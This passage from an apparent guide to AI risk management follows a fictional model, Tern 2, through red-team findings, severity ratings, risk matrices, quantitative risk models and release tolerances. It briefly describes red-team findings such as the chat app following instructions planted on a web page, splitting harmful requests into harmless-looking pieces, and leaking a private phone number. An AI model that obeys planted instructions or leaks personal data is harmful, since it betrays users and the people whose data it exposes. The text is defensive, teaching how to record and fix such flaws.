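Over-blocking should therefore have its own entry in the register instead of being filed under customer complaints, because it can hurt people. A doctor might get a worse answer about a poisoning, or a laboratory might take longer to develop a drug. For Tern 2, the scenario might be that M2 blocks a clinician's urgent question about a toxin. The developer could test this by having clinicians and researchers submit ordinary questions from their work and counting how many the filter blocks. It should link M2 to both this entry and R2, and note that the filter reduces R2 but increases over-blocking. Otherwise, someone who tightens the filter after a bad test result will see that R2 has fallen and have no reason to check whether the filter now blocks more clinicians' questions.

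## Turning a red-team result into a finding attached to a risk

Nobody has checked whether removing personal details from Tern 2's training data (M3) worked, so the developer repeats the phone-number test for R3. In November 2026, a tester opens the chat app, turns web search off, and asks for the phone number of a private person whose details were on a web page in the original training data. Tern 2 gives the real number. The tester posts a screenshot in the team's chat channel, where several colleagues express alarm but take no further action.

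A finding is a recorded test result that someone else can reproduce and that bears on at least one risk, so a screenshot alone isn't a finding. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that organisations need a process to track, rank and fix the problems testers identify, and to check that the fixes don't cause new ones. Without that process, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

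### What the testers write down

Red-team findings cover much more than security flaws. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a definition of AI red-teaming from a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The definition includes harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and possible misuse. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. A chemist, a lawyer and a hacker will describe their findings in very different ways unless the developer gives them a common format.

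*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five parts Microsoft's red team uses to model each problem. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In one case study, the team tested whether a language model could run a spoken scam, which is close to R1.

| Part | What it records | Microsoft's scam test | Tern 2's phone number |
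|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | A state-of-the-art language model | The chat app |
| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer | An ordinary user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages, the methods, and the steps for repeating the test | How the testers automated the scam | How the tester asked for the number |
| Weakness | What made the result possible | Too little safety training | The number was still in the training data (suspected) |
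| Impact | The harm that could follow | The victim loses money or has their identity stolen | The person gets threatening calls |

The actor can be someone who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Testing for R4 requires this approach because the store managers who use the hiring tool don't mean to discriminate.

Recording the weakness separately from the impact also helps. One attack may exploit several weaknesses and cause several kinds of harm, and one weakness may need more than one mitigation, so these are the same relationships that trace links record. Testers see what a model does but often have to guess why. The tester can't be sure that the number was still in the training data until someone searches the data, so the record should mark the weakness as suspected.

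Microsoft's five parts don't include the model version or the number of attempts. The published scam test doesn't name the model or give a success rate. A public paper can reasonably leave these out, but whoever fixes the problem needs both. Results may not carry over between models in the same family. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

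The phone number and the exact steps belong in a restricted file that the finding links to. Dozens of people may be able to read the register, so copying the number into it would leak the number again. Sensitive details from a finding about R2 also belong in a restricted file.

### Recording the configuration

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, a nonprofit and an AI developer disagreed about what a test had measured. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) examined 151,872 answers from seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot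 and one in ten for ChatGPT.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web interface.

Testers can settle this by labeling every answer with the interface that produced it and calculating an error rate for each interface. The nonprofit's published summary gives only one rate for Claude, so readers can't make this comparison. If the web rate were much lower, Anthropic's objection would hold for its own app. The developer-interface result would still matter, because other companies build products on that interface and voters may use them. Each configuration would then have its own finding, and perhaps a different team to fix it.

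Language is part of the configuration too. In the same study, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A record with only the description "tested on voting questions" would not show this difference.

For the phone number, the tester should record:

- the exact build of Tern 2, since a developer can change a model without changing its name
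- the interface, the language and the date
- whether web search was on, and which other tools were available
- the standing instructions, and which filters were running
- the sampling settings, which control how much the answers vary from one attempt to the next

Many published evaluations don't report what access and resources the evaluators had, including whether the safeguards were on. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The average score for access and resources was 0.35. Thirteen reports gave no information on the topic, and none gave full information. The scores measure only what the reports disclose, so some of the evaluations may have been excellent, but a reader couldn't repeat them.

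Staufer and colleagues also recommend stating what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a change to a component. Any new build of Tern 2 or a change to the filters would make the phone number result obsolete.

### Counting successes and attempts

The screenshot shows one success but not how many times the tester asked, so the tester asks the same question in 200 separate conversations. Tern 2 gives the real number in 6 of them and refuses or makes up a number in the other 194. The six correct answers are very unlikely to be lucky guesses.

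The observed rate is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. Another 200 conversations would probably give a slightly different figure, so the finding needs a range as well. Wilson's formula is a good choice when successes are rare:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.03), n is the number of attempts (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler formula in many textbooks gives 0.6% to 5.4%, which understates both ends.

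At a rate of 3%, someone who asks 20 times has a 46% chance of getting the number at least once (1 − 0.97²⁰). Because the true rate is uncertain, the chance could be anywhere from about 24% to 73%.

The same arithmetic makes the leak hard to reproduce. If the true rate is 3%, a colleague who repeats the test 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing nothing, and might close the report as "could not reproduce". To have a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once, the colleague needs about 100 attempts at that rate, and more than 200 if the rate is 1.4%. Teams used to ordinary software bugs, many of which appear every time, can easily stop too early.

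These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose the tester had instead asked about 20 people, ten times each, and again got 6 successes. All six might concern one person, whose number Tern 2 gave in 60% of attempts. The overall rate of 3% would then understate the risk to that person and overstate it for the other 19. The record should therefore include the results for each person as well as the total.

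### Duplicates and reports from outside

By the end of the week, the developer has received two more reports. A second tester got the same phone number from the same build of the chat app, and a customer complained that the app gave out her email address. The register also has F2, the phone number that Tern 1 reproduced in 2025.

Only the second tester's report is a duplicate. A workable rule is to merge two reports if they concern the same build and one fix would clearly resolve both. The email address report may have the same cause, but nobody knows yet, so it should stay separate but linked. F2 should also stay separate, because the developer tried to remove personal details after it, and merging it with the new result would hide that the removal missed something.

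The merged finding should still list everyone who reported it, because a leak that several people come across independently in one week is probably easy to find.

Duplicates can also occur across companies. The web page with the phone number may be in other developers' training data, and their models may reproduce it as well. Software security handles such cases through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately, the makers of the affected products get time to fix it, and the flaw gets a number in a shared catalogue so that everyone can refer to it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for an AI flaw-reporting system, notes that this practice has developed over three decades. It describes AI reporting as fragmented, and coordination as particularly hard when one flaw affects several systems.

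Outsiders have had good reasons not to report flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reviewed seven major developers and found that none fully protected good-faith outside testers. It also found that some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws, and that there were no well-established norms for disclosing flaws in generative AI. The customer with the email address can't be expected to know which build she used, so the developer needs a form that asks for what she does know, such as the date and the app, and needs staff who can look up the rest.

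*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes that developers publish a fuller statement of what each model is for, so that people can judge a reported flaw against it. Outside experts would hear disputed cases, and the reporter and the developer would settle the rest between themselves. Such a statement might have shortened the argument about election answers. If Anthropic had published a list of the safeguards that don't apply on its developer interface, the researchers could have planned their test accordingly.

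### Rating severity

A finding's severity determines how quickly someone has to act on it. It is different from the risk score, which also takes into account everything else known about R3.

Software teams usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw, and how the attack affects the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data and systems. CVSS fits many AI findings poorly. It has no field for a 3% success rate, and it can miss harms such as a hiring tool ranking people unfairly, because the tool's data may all remain secret, accurate and available.

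OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, is adapting CVSS for AI agents. Version 0.8 of its AI vulnerability scoring system (AIVSS), from March 2026, treats an agent as a "force multiplier" for an ordinary flaw. It starts with a CVSS score, then rates ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent, and adjusts the result for the threat and for existing mitigations. It also includes severity bands, advice on using scores in product release decisions, and a machine-readable report format.

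AIVSS suits some of Tern 2's findings much better than others. OWASP lists ten core risks, including tool misuse and access control violations. One of them, manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions, describes F3 well, because the chat app followed instructions from a web page. None of the ten describes a model that reproduces a phone number from its training data or ranks job applicants unfairly. A developer that rated all its findings with AIVSS could get precise scores for F3 but nearly meaningless ones for R3 and R4.

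There's also a statistical problem, which OWASP notes in a caveat. Ratings such as 1, 2 and 3 put things in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 2 to 3. Arithmetic on such ratings can produce a decimal score that looks like a measurement. The score is useful for sorting a queue, but it can't show that a flaw rated 8 is twice as bad as one rated 4.

For a mixed set of findings, a short scale in plain words may work better. Tern 2's developer might use this one:

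| Severity | When it applies | Temporary measure within | Lasting fix within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Someone could die, or many people could suffer serious harm | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| High | An ordinary user could cause serious harm to someone | 1 week | 3 months |
| Medium | The harm is limited, or causing it takes unusual skill | 1 month | 6 months |
| Low | The result is wrong or embarrassing but harms nobody | Not needed | Next version |

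The phone number finding is rated high because a person who has moved to escape a violent partner could be in danger if the partner got their new number. The 3% rate does little to lower the rating, since asking again is easy.

Severity depends on what a wrong answer leads to, so it helps to count harmful errors separately. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that 13.9% of the voting answers were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

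The number of people exposed also matters. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates from a week's sample that about 0.51% of US conversations in Anthropic's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Multiplying this by the one-in-three error rate would not give the share of conversations with a wrong answer, because the error rate covers only questions about how to vote and was measured partly on a different interface, while the 0.51% covers every kind of election question in the app.

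### Attaching the finding, assigning it and setting a deadline

The result can now go into the register. It becomes F5, because the supermarket's hiring figures took F4.

| Field | F5 |
|---|---|
| Summary | Tern 2 gave a stranger a private person's real phone number |
| Version and date | Build of 2 November 2026, tested on 10 November |
| Configuration | Chat app, English, web search off, standard instructions and filters |
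| Result | 6 of 200 conversations (3%, 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%), all about one person |
| Suspected weakness | The number was still in the training data after M3 |
| Severity | High |
| Risks | R3; R1 (provisional) |
| Mitigation tested | M3 |
| Related reports | F2; the customer's email address |
| Evidence | Restricted file, open to four named people |
| Assigned to | An engineer on the training-data team |
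| Deadlines | Temporary measure by 17 November; lasting fix by 10 February |

F5 links directly to R3 because it is exactly the event in R3's scenario. It also bears on the fraud risk, R1, because private phone numbers help fraudsters reach their victims and sound as if they know them. But R1 concerns criminals who use the API, and the tester used the chat app, so this link should stay provisional until somebody repeats the test through the API. It's also weaker than the link to R3, because a fraudster who wants thousands of numbers can probably buy a list more cheaply, while someone looking for one particular person may have no other source.

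Recording the reason for each link lets the developer update the two risks separately. If the API test finds nothing, the developer can reconsider the link to R1 and leave R3 unchanged. If the API does leak numbers, the head of trust and safety, who owns R1, needs to know even though another team is building the fix.

The testers shouldn't have to fix what they find. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop mitigations. This lets the testers move on to the next product, but it can leave a finding that neither team takes responsibility for. F5 therefore goes to a named engineer rather than to the data team as a whole. The head of data, who owns R3, remains answerable for the risk.

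F5 has two deadlines because the lasting fix may be slow. Removing the phone number from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned it, and training a new model could take months. A filter that blocks private phone numbers in answers could be ready within the week. If the form had only one deadline, the developer would have to choose between a date the engineer can't meet and one that leaves the number exposed until February.

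Majumdar and colleagues point out that an organisation doesn't have to address every risk its testers identify. A developer with hundreds of findings will leave some minor ones unaddressed. It should record each of these decisions, with the reason and the name of the person who made it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the developer chose to leave a finding or forgot about it.

### When a finding fits no entry

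*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2024 exercise in which testers tried using NIST's generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) as a framework for red-teaming. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran the exercise with a US government partner at a security conference. An online qualifying round, open to any adult living in the United States, had enrolled 457 people. The organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. Four companies submitted models or applications. The testers tried to produce failures in six risk categories, then assessed how useful the categories had been for each task.

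Testers found 139 new ways around the AI systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's tool for making video avatars. NIST never published the report on these tests, reportedly for political reasons. One of the testers confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report was never released, and hints that the change of government in January 2025 was the cause.

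WIRED, which revealed the report's existence in August 2025, wrote that the report found some of NIST's categories too poorly defined to be useful in practice. This is plausible, as Kennedy and colleagues cite a broader criticism that popular lists of risks are too general for most tests because norms and values differ so much between settings. But without the report, outsiders can't tell which categories caused problems, or how many of the 139 results didn't clearly fit any category.

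A developer's own register can have the same trouble, and a tester with a result that fits nowhere will be tempted to put it under the nearest heading or drop it. A better option is a holding list for unattached findings, with one person responsible for it and a limit of, say, two weeks for each item. That person can then do one of four things:

- **Link it after all,** if the finding fits an entry that the tester didn't know about.
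- **Add a scenario to an existing entry,** if the entry covers this kind of harm but its wording is too narrow.
- **Open a new entry,** if the finding needs different tests, mitigations or owners.
- **Close it and give the reason,** if no harm could plausibly follow.

For Tern 2, F3 still needs its own entry. The developer could base the description on OWASP's agent scenarios, leave the score blank, and name a temporary owner. If Tern 2 instead gave out a large company's main switchboard number, the developer could close the finding the same day.

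A critical finding should get a temporary measure within a day, even if the register has no matching risk yet.

The share of findings that end up on the holding list is a rough test of the register. If it's one in fifty, the entries probably cover what testers find. If it's one in five, the entries are too narrow or the register is missing a whole area of risk.

### What a clean result can prove

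Suppose the engineer adds the filter, and the tester asks the same question in 200 new conversations. Tern 2 doesn't give the number once.

As with the earlier example of 1,000 people, a clean result only puts an upper limit on the rate. To find that limit, we look for the rate at which 200 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.015

The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. (A shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.) At that rate, someone who asks 20 times would have a 26% chance of getting the number.

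The filter very likely helped. If it had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 65 chance that all six leaks in the 400 conversations fell in the first 200. But this doesn't tell the developer whether the leak is now rare enough. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a leak. F5 should stay open until the developer has chosen a target and run enough attempts to show that the leak rate meets it.

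Even 3,000 clean attempts would not prove that the model never gives out the number. Around 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and this applies even more strongly to language models. The 1.5% limit holds only for one question, about one person, in English, in the chat app. A different wording might get the number half the time, and asking the original question another 10,000 times would never reveal that. The statistics assume that future attempts will resemble the tested ones, but someone determined to get the number will keep trying new approaches.

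The objection is correct, and making more attempts doesn't resolve it. Majumdar and colleagues accept that testing before release can't anticipate every problem, and recommend continued monitoring afterwards. Red-teaming is still useful for finding new problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from benchmarking, which measures kinds of harm already defined, while red-teamers also explore unfamiliar ones. Once a tester has discovered a leak, the developer can turn it into a fixed set of questions about many people, in several wordings and languages, and run the set on every new build. That gives a meaningful rate for the known problem, and the testers can return to looking for unknown ones.

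A test that finds nothing is still some evidence that a risk is less likely, and its strength depends on who tested, for how long and with what access. If two specialists spend a month on Tern 2 with the safeguards switched off and find no personal data, that is stronger evidence against R3 than an intern finding none after asking 200 questions in an afternoon. No formula converts that difference into a percentage, but the developer can record these details with the result and write "no leak found in 200 attempts at this question" instead of "resolved".

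## Scoring a risk and setting the level that is acceptable

F5, the leaked phone number, now belongs to R3, but no entry in Tern 2's register has a score yet. The developer needs scores to decide which risks to work on first. It also needs a *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept, to decide whether it can release a model.

### The risk matrix

The usual tool for scoring a risk is a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings to get a score from 1 to 25. Measure 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position in a matrix, or a probability distribution.

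Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what such grids can and can't do mathematically. One problem is that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose probability runs from 0 to 1 and loss from 0 to 100, each in five equal bands:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.41 (band 3) | 0.39 (band 2) |
| Loss | 41 (band 3) | 59 (band 3) |
| Matrix score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
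| Expected loss | 0.41 × 41 = 16.8 | 0.39 × 59 = 23.0 |

Risk A gets the higher score because it is just above the bottom of both its bands, while B is near the top of both. The cell that scores 9 covers expected losses from 16 to 36, and the cell that scores 6 covers losses from 8 to 24. Where the ranges overlap, the scores can rank two risks in the wrong order. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs.

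The errors are worst when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox showed that decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random ones. Tern 2's register looks much like this, with leaked phone numbers as a frequent, mild risk and a pathogen as a rare, severe one. The lowest likelihood band in the example runs from 0 to 20%, so a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-six chance both score 1. Bands that each cover a tenfold range would separate those two, but a single cell would then cover a hundredfold range of expected losses.

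Scores can also lead a developer to spend money badly. Cutting a risk's probability from 0.59 to 0.41 leaves its score unchanged, while cutting it from 0.41 to 0.39 lowers the score by a third. The ratings are subjective too. One person might rate the severity of R1 by what a typical fraud victim loses and another by the total for all victims, and they could reach opposite conclusions.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) concludes from criticisms like these that organisations should switch to fully quantitative assessment, with real units and probability distributions. But a team can rate forty risks with a matrix in an afternoon and couldn't build forty probability distributions in a year. Discussing the ratings is often more useful than the scores themselves, because two people who argue over whether R1 is a 3 or a 5 may discover that they have different scenarios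 in mind. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that quantitative scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

A risk matrix is good enough to separate the risks that need attention this month from those that can wait, but it shouldn't be used to decide which of two risks with similar scores is worse, or whether a model is safe to release.

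### Alternatives to the matrix

NVIDIA's safety framework adds a third factor, defining risk as likelihood × severity × observability (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Engineers have long used a similar formula in failure mode and effects analysis, where a fault that is hard to detect gets a worse score. The extra factor would suit R3, because someone whose phone number leaks may never find out how a stranger got it. But multiplying three ratings has the same faults as multiplying two. Stelling and colleagues also note that NVIDIA's formula doesn't seem to be connected to risk scenarios, and without a scenario it's unclear which event the likelihood refers to.

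Most developers of advanced models instead rely on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI has one for AI that improves itself, which is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. Thresholds have a big practical advantage because a developer can test for an ability before release without having to guess how many people would misuse it.

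Capability thresholds also have a weakness, because they track only part of what determines risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is a source of risk but doesn't measure the risk itself, which also depends on who wants to use the capability and how well the targets defend themselves. If banks got much better at stopping suspicious payments, the risk in R1 would fall even if Tern 2's capabilities stayed the same. Thresholds are hardly any use for R4, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased.

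### Modelling a risk in numbers

The most ambitious alternative is to break a scenario into steps and estimate each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, set out a way to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They choose a few representative scenarios, since in cybersecurity alone their lists of attackers, targets and methods gave 560 combinations. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. For R1, with invented numbers, the result might be:

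| | Without AI | With Tern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting this fraud | 100 | 120 |
| Campaigns per group per year | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 10% | 12.5% |
| Loss per successful campaign | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $8 million | $24 million |

Tern 2 triples the expected loss, mostly by letting each group run twice as many campaigns. A limit on how many messages a new customer can generate might therefore reduce the expected loss more than better refusals would. A score of 12 in a matrix would not show that most of the increase comes from the number of campaigns.

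The full method uses a range for each number. Experts give a low, a high and a best estimate, discuss their answers, and then revise them. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and combines them. The developer can use the resulting spread of possible losses to estimate the chance of losing more than, say, $50 million in a year.

Producing the inputs takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers experimented with replacing the experts with language models, and one person checked the answers for implausible values.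 Jackson and colleagues point out that using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems is circular.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a human reviewer would notice bad numbers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but it can't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

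The results may also be too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates probably understate risks where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, because they cover uncertainty about the average outcome and not the full range of outcomes. Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent. Two inputs that each have a 10% chance of being very high will both be very high 1% of the time if they are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always rise together. AI abilities do tend to rise together. For example, an AI model that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. These connections quickly become difficult to model. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Any scenario that nobody modelled also counts as zero risk, which is why participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested treating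 many current estimates as lower bounds.

Nobody can check a forecast against catastrophes that haven't happened. But Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can disagree about the total damage and still agree on which mitigation would help most, so a rough model is quite useful for choosing between a message limit and a better filter. It is much weaker evidence that a risk is below a given threshold, because showing that requires a cautious upper estimate.

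Tern 2's developer could reasonably score its entries in different ways:

| Entry | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| R1, fraud | $16 million a year more than without AI, with a range | The model above |
| R2, dangerous biology | A capability level, plus a rough chance of success per attempt for each kind of actor | Benchmarks, trials and expert estimates |
| R3, personal data | The share of people whose details leak, and how often | Tests on a random sample of people in the training data |
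| R4, job applicants | Blank | Nobody has compared equally qualified applicants |

The drawback is that nobody can add these up or rank them directly. The developer can still put all four on a matrix for the board, as long as each position links to the estimate it is based on.

### Key risk indicators, and when a finding should change a score

Rerunning a full risk model for every release would be impractical, so developers can use a *key risk indicator*, a measurable stand-in for the level of a risk, such as a benchmark score, that they can check more often. Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks that researchers accept as meaningful, whose tasks resemble steps in the scenario, and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. They then pick a benchmark task and ask experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that could reliably solve that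 task but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that converts a new model's benchmark score into a probability.

Some indicators should come from outside the model. For R1, the developer could follow police figures on scams or the price of stolen business accounts. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each risk indicator with one for the mitigations, called a *key control indicator*. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level. For example, once Tern 2 passes a certain biology benchmark, its filter might have to miss fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

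A new finding should change a risk's score only if it changes an input to that score. F1, splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, is relevant to both R1 and R2. It may let fraudsters run more campaigns, so the expected loss for R1 should rise. If it only helps with planning, the score for R2 should barely change, because better planning added very little to a lone actor's chance of success in the four-stage estimate.

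F5 should raise the estimate for R3, because any earlier estimate would have been based on the assumption that removing personal details from the training data had worked. How far to raise it is less clear, because F5 concerns one person, and the developer can't tell whether ten others or ten thousand are in the same position until it tests a random sample.

Some findings should not change the score. If a second tester reports the same phone number as the first, the developer has already counted that evidence. A jailbreak shouldn't raise the score if the developer had already assumed that attackers would get past the filter. Publicity about a failure shouldn't raise it either. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and overestimate the chance of another.

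The same work recommends *Bayesian* methods, which combine an earlier belief with new evidence according to how well the evidence separates the possibilities. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that Tern 2 can teach laboratory work. A model that can teach it would pass a certain benchmark 90% of the time, and a model that can't would still pass 45% of the time. If Tern 2 passes, the chance becomes:

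(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.45) ≈ 46%

If it fails, the chance becomes:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.55) ≈ 7%

Failing is much stronger evidence than passing here, because many harmless models pass. For R2, the earlier estimate put a lone actor's chance of success at 2.25% if Tern 2 can teach laboratory work and 0.45% if it can't. After a pass, the average of the two, weighted by how likely the developer thinks each case is, rises from about 1.0% to 1.3% per attempt. On a matrix with five equal likelihood bands, both averages would score 1, so the register would show no change.

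### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how signatories decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. For each one, they define *systemic risk tiers*. The tiers must be measurable, their definitions must refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. Signatories may add other measures, including estimates of the risk itself. They can use different criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the Code's four specified risks. R2 is one of those, so it needs tiers, perhaps these:

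| Tier | Beginners with Tern 2, compared with beginners who have only the internet | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete the laboratory tasks less than 1.5 times as often | Standard safeguards |
| 2 | Complete them 1.5 to 3 times as often | Strong filter, identity checks, protection against theft |
| 3 | Complete them more than 3 times as often | No public release |

Signatories must also apply a safety margin that allows for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows why the margin matters. A developer using the best estimate of this ratio, which was below 1, would choose tier 1, while one using the upper end of the confidence interval, 2.62, would choose tier 2. The upper end is the better choice for a risk this severe.

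The developer then has to justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Under the Code, one unacceptable risk is enough to stop a release. Judging the overall risk is harder, because it isn't obvious how to add a discrimination risk to a biological one. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly judge risks one at a time in their frameworks, with little or no explanation of how to combine them.

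If a risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. A developer that goes ahead must explain in its report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. For Tern 2, one such condition might be a new jailbreak that works on most biology questions.

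CSET sees the main benefit as providers defining the tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is somewhat optimistic, because providers choose their own tiers and the Code lets them update their frameworks. But they must log each change with the reason for it and give the AI Office the new version, so a provider that loosened a tier the week before a launch would at least leave a record.

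Measure 3.4 requires a developer to estimate probability and severity, but Measure 4.1 lets it decide whether a risk is acceptable using capability tiers alone, so long as it can justify them. A developer could therefore estimate that R2 had doubled because more people were attempting it, and still find Tern 2 in the same tier. The Code permits developers to include the risk estimate in the tier definitions, and it would be sensible to do so.

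### Absolute tolerances and comparisons with competitors

Older industries often set the tolerance as a fixed number. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

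A fixed tolerance doesn't change when other companies get careless, and outsiders can see if someone loosens it. But it can be hard to measure whether a risk is within the tolerance. Tern 2's developer could test whether the chat app leaks a phone number in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but no existing method could show that the yearly chance of a catastrophe under R2 is below one in a million. Perhaps for this reason, developers tend to publish only half of a tolerance, if any. OpenAI's framework, for example, specifies how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe harm, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from it what probability of such harm the company would accept.

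Some developers also judge their risks against those of competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit references to this in at least six companies' frameworks. In one that is among the clearest, OpenAI says it may reduce its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, provided that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer.

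The argument for this is that a safeguard does little good if an attacker can use another company's model instead, while the company that keeps it still bears the cost. Anthropic takes the argument further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company's policy warns that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of the policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by a lead author of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and accepts that Anthropic had given many people a different impression.

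Williams and colleagues raise several objections. A company can't easily find out how capable a competitor's model is, or which safeguards protect it. Accidents such as harmful health advice increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm even if the first is just as bad. Attackers can combine two models with different strengths. If every company has such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to weaken their safeguards at once.

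The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* compares an AI developer that relies on marginal risk to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would excuse the laboratory just because others were equally careless. A reply under the post imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The first two already bring the total to 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points and can describe its own contribution as small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns that if companies take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

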